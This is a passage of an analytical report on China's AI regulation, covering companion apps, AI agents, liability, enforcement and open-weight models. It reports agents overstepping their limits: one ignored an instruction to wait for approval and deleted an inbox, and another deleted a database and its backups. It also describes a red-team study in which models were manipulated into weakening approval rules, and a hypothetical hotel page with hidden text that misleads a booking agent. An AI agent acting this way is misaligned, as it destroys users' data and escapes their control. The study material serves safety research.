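The case is strongest for minors. In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 of them, and over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" (Xinhua, 2026). This is worrying, but a single survey can't show whether AI makes children withdraw from people or attracts children who were already lonely.

The evidence about the products is more direct. According to the *Economic Observer*, reports in late May 2026 revealed that several companion apps let users skip the minors' mode with one tap, produced sexual innuendo and charged for intimate scenes. A technology executive who had studied the industry said that one product's target user was a girl of about 14 in a small city. Users spent two to three hours at a time on some of these apps. Earlier, a product manager for MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, had said that 80% of users would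 have suggestive or explicit conversations with their characters. MiniMax withdrew Glow from several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic content.

Companies also have a commercial reason to encourage dependence. Some companion products that Chinese teams built for foreign markets message users after a few days away to ask whether they are seeing someone else. A character that always agrees with the user and objects when they leave could plausibly harm a lonely teenager, and families in the United States have sued over suicides they link to chatbots. It is much less clear that a reminder every two hours would prevent such harm.

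### The case against

Some of the people the rules are meant to protect valued their characters a great deal. One student about to enter her last year of school had talked to a character based on a favourite singer for more than 200 days. Other pupils had insulted her for a condition affecting her legs, and her basic instruction to the character was not to look down on her. When she mentioned her legs, it comforted her and did not keep telling her to go to hospital. She described this as relief from pain, though it could also be the flattery that regulators fear. An abrupt shutdown took that kind of relief away without replacing it.

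The main legal objection to the rules is their vague wording. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the final text still defines its central concepts poorly and leaves it unclear which companies have which duties. They propose a general definition with a list of covered services, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They would also consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection, because the current categories are based only on age. A list of covered services might have let Doubao keep its language tutors.

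Crisis detection reduces users' privacy, because to notice that a user is suicidal, a provider has to analyse some of that person's most intimate conversations and then perhaps call a parent. It is also expensive. The founder of an AI companion company that closed in 2025 told the *Economic Observer* that compliance would require several layers of filters plus human reviewers, which small companies can hardly afford.

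How far the rules should protect adults is also disputed. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws let adults decide how close to get to a machine and intervene mainly to prevent suicide or self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their relationships with other people. Someone who accepts the American view could support the ban on virtual partners for minors and still object to the rule against "excessively catering" to adults.

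The companion rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so companies can move their riskiest products abroad. The executive who had studied the industry concluded that Chinese companies should sell plain tools at home and emotional companionship overseas. Many companion apps that Chinese teams sell abroad already contain sexual or violent material that the teams could not offer in China.

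## How do the rules treat AI agents?

China regulates AI agents mostly under rules written for chatbots. A policy document from May 2026 promises stricter treatment in sensitive fields but leaves most of the details for later. It also promotes the rapid spread of agents. A user who loses money because of an agent's mistake will usually have to prove that a company was at fault.

These agents carry out tasks, unlike the custom characters that Chinese apps also called agents.

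### Why reviewing text is not enough

China's security assessment grades a model's answers, but an agent can write an acceptable message while it deletes the wrong files. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) calls the danger in what a model says "response risk" and the danger in what an agent does "operational risk". It cites a security researcher at Meta whose agent started deleting her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. In another case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's main database and the backups.

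The researchers tested nine models in a simulated office. A simulated user first asked for harmless edits to files and later slipped in a dangerous request, such as weakening an approval rule. A model failed only if it changed a file into a state the researchers had defined as unsafe. On average, models failed 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite failed more than 80% of the time. These were deliberate attacks, so the rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

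The study describes an agent as a system of three parts:

S = (M, H, E)

*M* is the model, *H* is the "harness" (the software that gives the model its tools and permissions), and *E* is the environment, such as a folder of files. Changing only the harness can greatly change the risk. In one harness, GPT-5.3 failed just 3.8% of the time, although it also did less of the harmless work.

China's filing process focuses on the model. An agent that can only read a calendar and one that can empty a bank account could both run on the same filed model, and their 1,000 test answers would look the same.

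### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, went viral in China in early 2026. According to China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), it spread first among developers, small businesses and enthusiasts, then drew in cloud providers, local governments and big technology companies.

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. When a user sends an instruction through a messaging app such as WeChat or Feishu, OpenClaw passes it to a model through an API. The model splits the job into steps and selects a tool for each. OpenClaw then opens the browser, edits the file or calls the other service, reports the result to the model and waits for the next step. It can keep working while the user is offline. A person without technical training can install it in under an hour with some technical guidance.

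OpenClaw calls a model many times for each task, so cheap Chinese APIs made it much more affordable to run. China Briefing also credits the government's support for AI and competition between cloud companies.

OpenClaw fits awkwardly into the filing system. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so someone who installs OpenClaw on a personal laptop and connects it to a filed model apparently has nothing to file. A company that sold access to a hosted version would probably need at least to register it, but registration would not include a check on what the agent may do with someone's email.

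Public bodies have received both encouragement and warnings. The regulator's general guide to AI models in government, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourages offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. It also urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors, which would discourage a county office from installing OpenClaw on its own. Guidance on agents in the courts, published by the research institute SRIBD, mentions OpenClaw by name and recommends "bold exploration, prudent application", but firmly rejects replacing judges with machines.

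### The framework of May 2026

The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) links the document to Beijing's target of 70% adoption of smart terminals and AI agents by 2027. The target suggests that the government wants to promote agents as well as contain them.

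The document translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* divides an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users must be able to know what the agent does on its own and must have the final say. The document doesn't assign particular actions to these groups, so it is unclear whether an agent may, for example, make a small payment without asking.

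It also divides agents by where people use them:

| | Sensitive sectors and key industries | Lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses are allowed | Mostly companies, platforms and industry bodies |
| Main controls | Filing, testing and product recalls | Self-assessment, reporting of information and platform rules |

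The recall is a notable addition because it can be used when a product does damage after launch. Geopolitechs expects agents for finance, medicine, courts and government approvals to face the heaviest requirements, so companies in those fields will need more than a capable model to release a product.

Many useful agents will fall into both columns. An office assistant that can pay invoices is also a financial product of sorts, and a shopping agent is an everyday tool that handles money. If regulators classify agents by setting alone, a harmless scheduling agent in a hospital could face more checks than an assistant with access to its owner's savings. The document mentions "potential impacts" as well as the setting, so regulators could avoid this.

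Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. This argument is reasonable as long as someone sets those limits. The Meta researcher had given her agent an instruction, which it ignored. It would have been much harder for the agent to delete emails if the software had denied it permission.

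### What is binding today

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the May document as high-level. The document sets out what officials should build, and most of its requirements will bind companies only once regulators write them into rules or mandatory standards.

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Filing or registration of a public generative AI service | Binding |
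| Labels on AI-generated content | Binding |
| Companion rules, if an agent offers sustained emotional interaction | Binding |
| Users' final say over an agent's actions | Policy |
| Special filing, testing and recall of agents in sensitive sectors | Policy |
| Mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security | Planned, with no deadline in the May document |

The last row is the closest the May document comes to a mandatory safety standard for agents. It covers individual sectors, and the government says only that it will "support" the work. A broader AI law is further off, although PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 plan called for faster progress on AI legislation. Beijing acted much more quickly on ownership, blocking a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus about two weeks before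 the framework came out.

General laws, including the Civil Code and the personal information law, also apply to agents. For now, these laws probably pose a greater legal risk to an agent's provider than any rule about agents.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The Supreme People's Court addressed liability in its Opinion of 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion is a judicial policy document, which creates no new law but carries a lot of practical authority with lower courts.

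Chinese law has three standards of liability. Under ordinary fault liability, the person who suffered the loss must generally prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Article 3 of the Opinion makes ordinary fault the default for AI, and the other two standards apply only where a law provides for them. According to Zhao, the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.

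To decide whether someone was at fault, judges should consider:

- how and where people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how much harm it could do
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

The Opinion lists autonomy as one factor in the duty of care and leaves judges to weigh it, without setting a rule that more autonomy means a stricter duty. In practice, autonomy will often count against the provider, since a user has less chance to catch an error that an agent makes alone. But a user who deliberately let the agent act without limits may be held responsible for that choice.

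The Supreme People's Court has also warned companies not to rely too heavily on the fault rule. Providers must act on notices of infringing output, and in an explanation published two days after the Opinion, the court added that they could be liable even without a notice if the infringement was obvious. Notices do little to help with a bad purchase by an agent, because the money has already been spent by the time the user complains.

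Robots may face a stricter standard than chatbots, because manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault. In the case about the wrong campus address, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service and applied the ordinary fault test instead of strict product liability, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. A robot that injures a warehouse worker looks much more like a product, and the Opinion has a separate article on AI products. The worker would still have to show that the robot was defective.

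Chinese courts have not settled how to divide liability among the companies behind a robot. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that a Hangzhou judge has proposed "layered liability", but this is not a rule of the Supreme People's Court. Cars offer a partial precedent, because the Court's Opinion allows the driver, manufacturer and seller to share liability for a crash involving driver assistance. Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing explained on state television that each party pays according to its responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares.

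### A wrong purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to book one hotel night for up to 500 yuan, and the agent books three non-refundable nights for 1,350 yuan. The user needed only one night, worth 450 yuan, and sues the agent's provider for the other 900.

The user has to show a loss, fault by the provider, and a causal link between them. The loss is clear, so the case mostly turns on fault:

| What happened | Likely result |
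|---|---|
| The agent showed the dates and the total, and the user approved them | The user probably loses, having had an easy chance to stop the mistake |
| The user had set a limit of 500 yuan in the app, and the software let the agent exceed it | The user has a strong case, since a spending cap is simple to enforce |
| The user had switched off all confirmations after a clear warning | The court may leave most or all of the loss with the user |
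| Hidden text on the hotel's page tricked the agent | The result depends on whether the provider used the known defences; the hotel may also be liable |

These are predictions from the court's list of factors, and a judge could weigh them differently. A user might also rely on the contract with the provider, or dispute the booking with the hotel. The dispute with the hotel would depend on whether a booking made by an AI binds its user, which the Opinion's fault rule doesn't cover. In the campus case, the Hangzhou court held that an AI is not a legal person and cannot act as its provider's messenger or agent. It would be odd if a user's AI could still bind the user, but online shopping would hardly work if buyers could disown orders placed by software.

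The user would also struggle to prove fault, because the provider holds the logs and a 900-yuan claim would not cover the cost of an expert to read them. The May framework calls for traceable records of what agents do in key settings, which would help, but keeping them is not yet mandatory. The fault rule therefore puts little pressure on a provider whose agent makes many small mistakes.

A user who had installed OpenClaw would find it even harder to recover the money. The Supreme People's Court says courts may find no liability for someone who gives away open-source code and openly explains its functions and security risks. This clause is in the Opinion's section on intellectual property, so a court might not apply it to a lost hotel payment. Even without that protection, the user would have to prove fault by volunteers who never handled the booking, or by a model company that only supplied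 text through an API.

### Agents built into phones

A phone agent can read the screen and press buttons in other companies' apps, much as the phone's user would. This makes it useful for comparing prices or ordering food, but also brings it into conflict with those companies.

ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone in December 2025. Users soon reported trouble logging in to Tencent's WeChat, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate that app. No regulator had announced a ban. The CAC approved the assistant in summer 2026, but the approval does not require Tencent or anyone else to let the assistant operate their apps.

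App owners have good reasons to keep agents out. A payment app that can't tell its customer's tap from an agent's will find it harder to stop fraud. Owners also have commercial reasons, since a customer whose agent does the shopping doesn't see advertisements and may be sent to a competitor.

The May framework calls for common interfaces between agents and apps, and for "fair and reasonable" platform rules. It gives agents no right to enter an app against the wishes of the app's owner, and a user's permission to operate an account does not settle whether the owner must cooperate. The Supreme People's Court's Opinion directs judges to curb monopolies and unfair competition that use AI, and to protect companies' equal opportunity to develop AI. ByteDance could cite the Opinion against a competitor that blocks its agent, and the competitor could reply that the agent is exploiting its app unfairly.

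When a phone agent in China can't perform a task, regulation is only one possible cause. Another is a commercial block, which can apply to one company's agent and disappear after a deal. A regulatory limit should affect every company's agent in the same field.

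## How strictly are the rules enforced, and when are they relaxed?

Chinese regulators remove AI content and small AI products in large numbers, but no large fine against a leading chatbot developer has become public. They are most willing to relax a rule before it takes effect, while companies and pro-growth ministries can still change the text. Regulators rarely relax the rules on political content.

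### What changed between April and July 2023

The Interim Measures are the clearest case of relaxation. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and issued the final text in July with six other agencies. The table compares the draft with the final text. The draft is quoted from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), and the final text from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

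| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public use | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
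| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics | Act only on illegal use; a warning can be enough |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Users' real names | Required | Not mentioned |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
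| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to chatbot developers, who could not have met the draft's standard. A provider whose chatbot gave the wrong year for a battle would have broken the draft rule, but it breaks the final one only if it did too little to prevent such errors. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move towards a negligence standard.

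The exemption for non-public use also helped, because the draft was ambiguous enough that a cautious company might have filed even its internal tools.

Some of the other concessions relaxed the rules less than they appear to. In practice, officials still require the security assessment for almost every public AI service, and the 2023 rules on deepfakes still require users' real names. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, write that providers no longer have to stop illegal content from reappearing within three months, but Article 14 still lists retraining among the ways to correct a model. The draft's maximum fine was only about $14,000, so dropping it did little for a company like Baidu. Regulators can still suspend a service or impose the higher fines in other laws.

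The final text is also stricter in places. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities, and users as well as providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other agencies to block foreign services that break the rules. The list of forbidden political content is almost unchanged.

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Singer and Sheehan add that legal scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, while Baidu lobbied quietly. Baidu had an interest in the outcome because it had already shown Ernie Bot and was waiting to release it.

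Beijing has softened other technology rules in a similar way. According to Zhang, the first draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which were dropped after heavy lobbying. In September 2023, after companies complained, the CAC proposed exempting most transfers of business data abroad from its security assessment. The final 2026 rules on AI companions were also milder than the draft.

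These cases may make officials look more lenient than they are. An agency that expects to make concessions has a reason to start by asking for more than it wants, so the final text may be close to what the CAC wanted all along.

### Campaigns and removals

Chinese agencies often enforce the law through campaigns, in which many offices act against one kind of offence for a few months. Zhang traces the method to the mass mobilisations of Mao's time. Campaigns help explain why observers disagree about how strict China is, since officials may ignore an offence for a year and then punish thousands of people for it in a month.

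In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the results of its second phase, and HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) adds those of the first.

| | Phase one, from April 2026 | Phase two, reported 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
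| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| AI goods taken off sale | Over 1,300 | – |
| Open datasets taken down | 9 | – |

In the first phase of a similar campaign in 2025, the CAC reported acting against about 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removing about 960,000 items. All three figures were at least four times higher in the first phase of the 2026 campaign. Wider use of AI probably explains part of the increase. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that generative AI had more than 700 million users in China by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier.

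The number of products should be read with some caution, because Shanghai's regulator announced in June that it had removed more than 14,000 "agents", almost as many as the national total for phase one. Either Shanghai accounts for nearly all of that total or the two counts use different definitions.

The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. "False information" can cover political speech, but the published totals don't show how much of the removed content was political. They also don't show how many removals were mistakes or how many violations officials missed, so they are a better measure of how active the CAC is than of how strict it is.

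### Who is punished, and how severely

Small companies and individual accounts appear most often in the published cases. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, analyses four cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026:

| Company | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company in Sichuan | Its chatbot and image generator inside WeChat had no AI labels and no security assessment | Taken offline |
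| Technology company in Jiangsu | Two websites resold access to other companies' models without a security assessment | Warning, order to correct, measures against the staff responsible |
| Property company in Chongqing | Collected over 5,000 records of customers' faces for marketing without separate consent | Warning, order to correct, fine |
| Technology company in Shanghai | Collected too much personal data and sent it abroad without a security assessment | Order to correct, fine |

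Both fines were for privacy violations. The two companies that broke the rules on generative AI were not fined, but for a small company, losing the product can be a much heavier penalty than a fine. The Sichuan company had put neither visible labels nor hidden metadata on its output, and the visible labels were also missing from exported files. The Jiangsu company could not rely on the model developers' own compliance, which is a warning to the many small businesses that resell access to models.

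In a separate drive against false AI content without labels, regulators punished 13,421 accounts, according to a headline on HKCNA's site.

The CAC mostly describes large companies as helpers. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their checks on training data and output, and that Huawei's and Xiaomi's app stores rechecked apps they already offered. But size doesn't fully protect a company. Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

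The possible fines are small by the standards of Chinese technology regulation. Alibaba's antitrust fine during the crackdown of 2020–2022 was $2.8 billion, nearly 2,000 times the Cybersecurity Law's top fine for failing to stop prohibited information.

A lack of large fines is weak evidence of leniency, because companies may be complying early to avoid something worse, as ByteDance and Alibaba did when they withdrew their custom characters. Violations that continue in the open are better evidence. For example, reporters found nearly invisible AI labels in companion apps after the new rules took effect. That suggests real leniency, or at least that officials had not yet dealt with these apps.

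### The push to use AI

The government that runs these campaigns also wants people to use AI as widely as possible. Its main programme for this, AI Plus, promotes AI in manufacturing, services and public administration. The State Council's August 2025 plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

In July 2025, before the AI Plus plan came out, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a slogan the leadership uses to tell officials what it wants while leaving them to work out how. Hospitals used DeepSeek to help plan treatment, and local officials used it to search for missing people. Liaoning province announced that its AI industry would be worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Several cities, including Shanghai, also give companies vouchers that pay part of their computing costs.

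Some of this activity may be for show. Local officials advance their careers by showing enthusiasm for the leadership's priorities, and Singer and Sheehan point out that local governments and state-owned companies were adopting AI despite heavy debts. Private investors were less keen, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost 50% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

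Zhang argues that the state is too involved in the industry to regulate it harshly. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, especially for surveillance. A strict safety rule could therefore reduce the value of the state's own investments.

China's government set a 70% target for agents before it had written binding safety rules for them, which suggests that it is not cautious about AI in general. Chinese leaders also see slow progress as a danger, so they can be very risk-averse and still want faster releases. The title of law professor Zhang Linghan's 2023 commentary on the Interim Measures expresses the same concern, calling failure to develop the greatest threat to security.

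### The general AI law

China has planned a general AI law since 2023 but has not passed one. The State Council put a draft on its list of priorities that May, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Interim Measures Governing Generative AI Issued, AI Law on the Way* (2023). Singer and Sheehan write that the government then delayed the law as part of its turn towards growth and chose instead to adjust existing rules step by step.

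Scholars filled the gap with their own drafts of an AI law. Zhang Linghan helped lead the group that wrote one of them, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which CSET translated. It would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and it sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. Sun and Zeng note that another proposal, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did not appear to be limited to public services. A law based on that proposal could end the exemption that companies won in 2023.

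By April 2026 Zhang Linghan was defending China's approach of regulating AI without such a law. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) presents quick, targeted responses to concrete problems as the distinctive strength of Chinese regulation. Officials have moved quickly, issuing around 20 AI regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily.

Officials now promise to speed up the general AI law. An NDRC spokesman said so on 31 July 2026, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Another NDRC official repeated the promise at a press conference on 3 November, when China still had no unified national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature ended a session on 6 November with new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. On AI, it ratified an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization,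 according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Both promises came from the NDRC, the state planner, whose main job is growth, not from the CAC. This may mean the law will promote AI as much as restrict it, but the NDRC also coordinates AI policy and could simply be speaking for all the agencies involved.

### Zhang: strict on speech, easy on industry

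Zhang considers Chinese AI law strict only on speech and content, and argues that the Interim Measures did very little to protect the public. They served mainly to signal to investors, courts and local officials that the leadership wanted AI to grow, in Zhang's view. *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (Zhang, 2023) makes the same case for a general audience. Zhang does not recommend this approach, and warns that protecting large companies from accountability could eventually stifle innovation.

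According to The Decoder's summary of the theory, regulation is relaxed, then suddenly strict, then relaxed again, as happened with Alibaba and Tencent. Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once a danger from AI becomes obvious, but fears that it may be too late by then.

Much of what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits Zhang's account. The known penalties fell mostly on small companies, the Supreme People's Court made fault the default standard for AI liability, and China did not pass a general AI law. The rules on AI companions fit less well. They protect minors from a profitable product more than Zhang's account of the 2023 rules would suggest. But they followed reports of visible harm, and Zhang expects regulators to respond to such harm.

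No sudden crackdown on the leading AI developers had come by early December 2026. This doesn't refute the theory, which gives no date for a crackdown. The lack of a date is also the theory's main weakness, because a lenient year and a harsh year can both count as phases of the same cycle.

### Sheehan: rules follow confidence

Drawing on the history of how China makes its AI regulations, Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when China seems to be falling behind. Sheehan's earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), examined how officials and experts reach their decisions and what regulators elsewhere could learn from the process.

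| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% growth a year | Minimal |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown and the first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
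| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Pulled in both directions |

The softening of the Interim Measures is the best evidence for this account, but it also shows that the effect is slow. The CAC wrote its strict draft after ChatGPT had exposed China's gap with the United States. Singer and Sheehan explain that regulators at first followed their old habits, until scholars, companies and the NDRC pushed for looser rules. National confidence therefore affected the rules only through a bureaucratic argument that could have gone differently.

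For the period after DeepSeek's R1, Singer and Sheehan predicted only that control would probably tighten if the economy improved. The roughly 20 new AI regulations and the larger campaigns look like tightening, but the CAC also softened its companion rules and approved chatbots faster than ever. Singer and Sheehan had interpreted rising approvals in 2024 as a sign that officials trusted their ability to control models' output, so approvals and control can increase together.

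This makes the theory hard to test. When confidence and the economy push policy in opposite directions, almost any mixture of policies would fit. The first period is also hard to explain, because regulation was light even though growth was healthy. A proper test would need a measure of the leadership's confidence that doesn't rely on the policies it is supposed to explain.

### Political control as the constant aim

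The third account, CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, treats changes in economic policy as secondary. It describes Chinese regulation as reactive and enforcement as lax, but argues that the government will step in if a company or product challenges the Communist Party's control. It predicts that political limits will stay firm in both lenient and strict periods.

Two episodes in Zhang's paper support this. In April 2018, when regulation was at its lightest by Singer and Sheehan's account, Chinese app stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao over inappropriate content. The authorities then required more human oversight to bring the app's recommendations into line with socialist values. By February 2023, when the economy was weak and China was behind in AI, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, although no rule on generative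 AI existed yet.

Regulators followed the same pattern in the Interim Measures, keeping the political list but softening the rules on accuracy, profiling and fines. Researchers' measurements of censorship in 2025 and 2026 also show no general relaxation on politics, although companies differ a great deal.

But political control can't easily explain everything the CAC does. Virtual partners for minors don't obviously threaten the Party, and much of the 2026 campaign concerned impersonation and sexual content. If protecting "social stability" also counts as political control, then any rule could count, and the theory would no longer predict anything.

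Zhang and CEPA both expect firm political limits and lenient treatment of industry, so most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't favor one account over the other. If regulators heavily penalized ByteDance or Alibaba for a nonpolitical harm while the leadership still wanted growth, that would count against both. A clear economic recovery would be the best test of Sheehan's account. If Chinese AI also stayed strong and regulators still didn't tighten the rules, the link between confidence and control would look much weaker.

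## Why can anyone download models that are tightly controlled at home?

Chinese developers can publish their models because the domestic rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, and a file of weights is not a service. Publishing also helps them reach foreign users and saves them computing power, and the state encourages it. In late 2026 some developers began to restrict their releases. DeepSeek announced on 3 December that its most capable models would have to pass extra checks before their weights were published, and MiniMax withheld some abilities from the general version of its new flagship model.

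### The gap in the rules

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model, runs a public chatbot on it and uploads the weights to a foreign website. Under the Interim Measures, the company has to file the chatbot, but the upload alone requires no filing. A second Chinese company that downloads the weights and offers its own chatbot to the mainland public also has to file, but a developer in Brazil who does the same for Brazilian users does not.

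This makes sense because the CAC mainly wants to control what people in China read, and downloads abroad hardly affect that. The review would also do little about the dangers that worry critics of open weights, since it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities.

China's controls partly extend to downloadable models. Developers often use the same model for their chatbot and their download, so foreign users get much of the political training too. Regulators can also act against files on Chinese websites, as the CAC did when it took down nine open datasets in 2026. Since October 2026, companies have had to register some transfers of AI technology abroad.

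### Why companies give their models away

In a document about its training methods, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team that follows an open-source approach to make technology more widely available. It backs this up by releasing most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially, even competitors who could take business from DeepSeek by selling access to the same models.

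Meinhardt and colleagues point out that few developers of open models, in China or elsewhere, publish their training data and code along with the model. A user who downloads a Chinese model therefore usually can't check which texts the developer left out.

Publishing weights helps Chinese companies reach customers who would never send their data to China. A German bank that rejects DeepSeek's hosted service might still run a copy of the model on its own computers. The bank would pay DeepSeek nothing, but its engineers would learn to build on DeepSeek's models.

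Releasing the weights also saves the developer computing power, because whoever runs the model provides the chips. Chinese developers are short of that power. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4, its flagship model of December 2026, "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", and names a lack of fast memory as one of its main limits. But the shortage can't fully explain the releases, since a company short of chips could keep its weights private and charge more for access. MiniMax also reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chips handles three times as much work as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's best chips at the same output speed. If that is typical, some Chinese developers may soon find it easier to serve foreign customers themselves.

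Competition also encourages companies to let anyone download their models. Once one company gives away a good model, its rivals struggle to charge for a weaker one. Alibaba has another reason, because it sells cloud computing and a popular free model can bring it customers.

The state mostly encourages open release. The Supreme People's Court has told judges that they may excuse people who give away open-source code and explain its risks. Open models that run well on Chinese chips also help the government reduce its dependence on Nvidia. On 2 December 2026, a Yicai headline reported that 14 stocks linked to Huawei's Ascend chips had risen by the daily limit after an open release by DeepSeek.

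These motives overlap too much for outsiders to rank them with confidence, but they imply different behavior. A company that publishes its models mainly to win users should stop once they are good enough to sell, while one that believes in openness should continue.

### How the models reach people abroad

| Route | Who runs the model | Whose filter applies | Where the user's prompts go |
|---|---|---|---|
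| Developer's own app or API | The Chinese developer | The developer's | The developer's servers |
| Foreign host | A cloud or software company abroad | The host's, if any | The host's servers |
| Download | The user | The user's, if any | Nowhere else |

Almost anyone can download the largest models, but few people can run them. The memory needed for the weights alone is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

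M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.74 terabytes, which would require at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. M4 uses only 66 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it faster, but the rest still have to be stored where the computer can access them. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released the same week, would need only about 35 gigabytes and fit on one such chip. Most people who want to use the largest Chinese models therefore depend on someone else to host them.

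A Chinese model offered on a foreign website may still be run by a Chinese company. In Spörer's financial test, an intermediary passed Kimi queries on to Moonshot's own servers. A customer who wants to keep data out of China has to check which company runs the model as well as which one sells access to it.

### Foreign restrictions on the apps

DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States by 27 January 2025, a week after its release, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. Governments reacted quickly, and CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the first to block the app or ban it from government devices because of how it handles data. In the United States, NASA and the Navy told their employees not to use DeepSeek.

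These restrictions mostly concern the hosted service, and a ban on government devices still leaves private citizens free to use the app. Digital Watch notes that Chinese rules could require access to users' data, but that people who run the model on private servers can keep their data secure. Running a private copy keeps prompts away from DeepSeek, although a badly secured server could still expose them. The restrictions have given Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, because a downloaded copy avoids the problem that governments objected to.

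### Concordia's shutdown test

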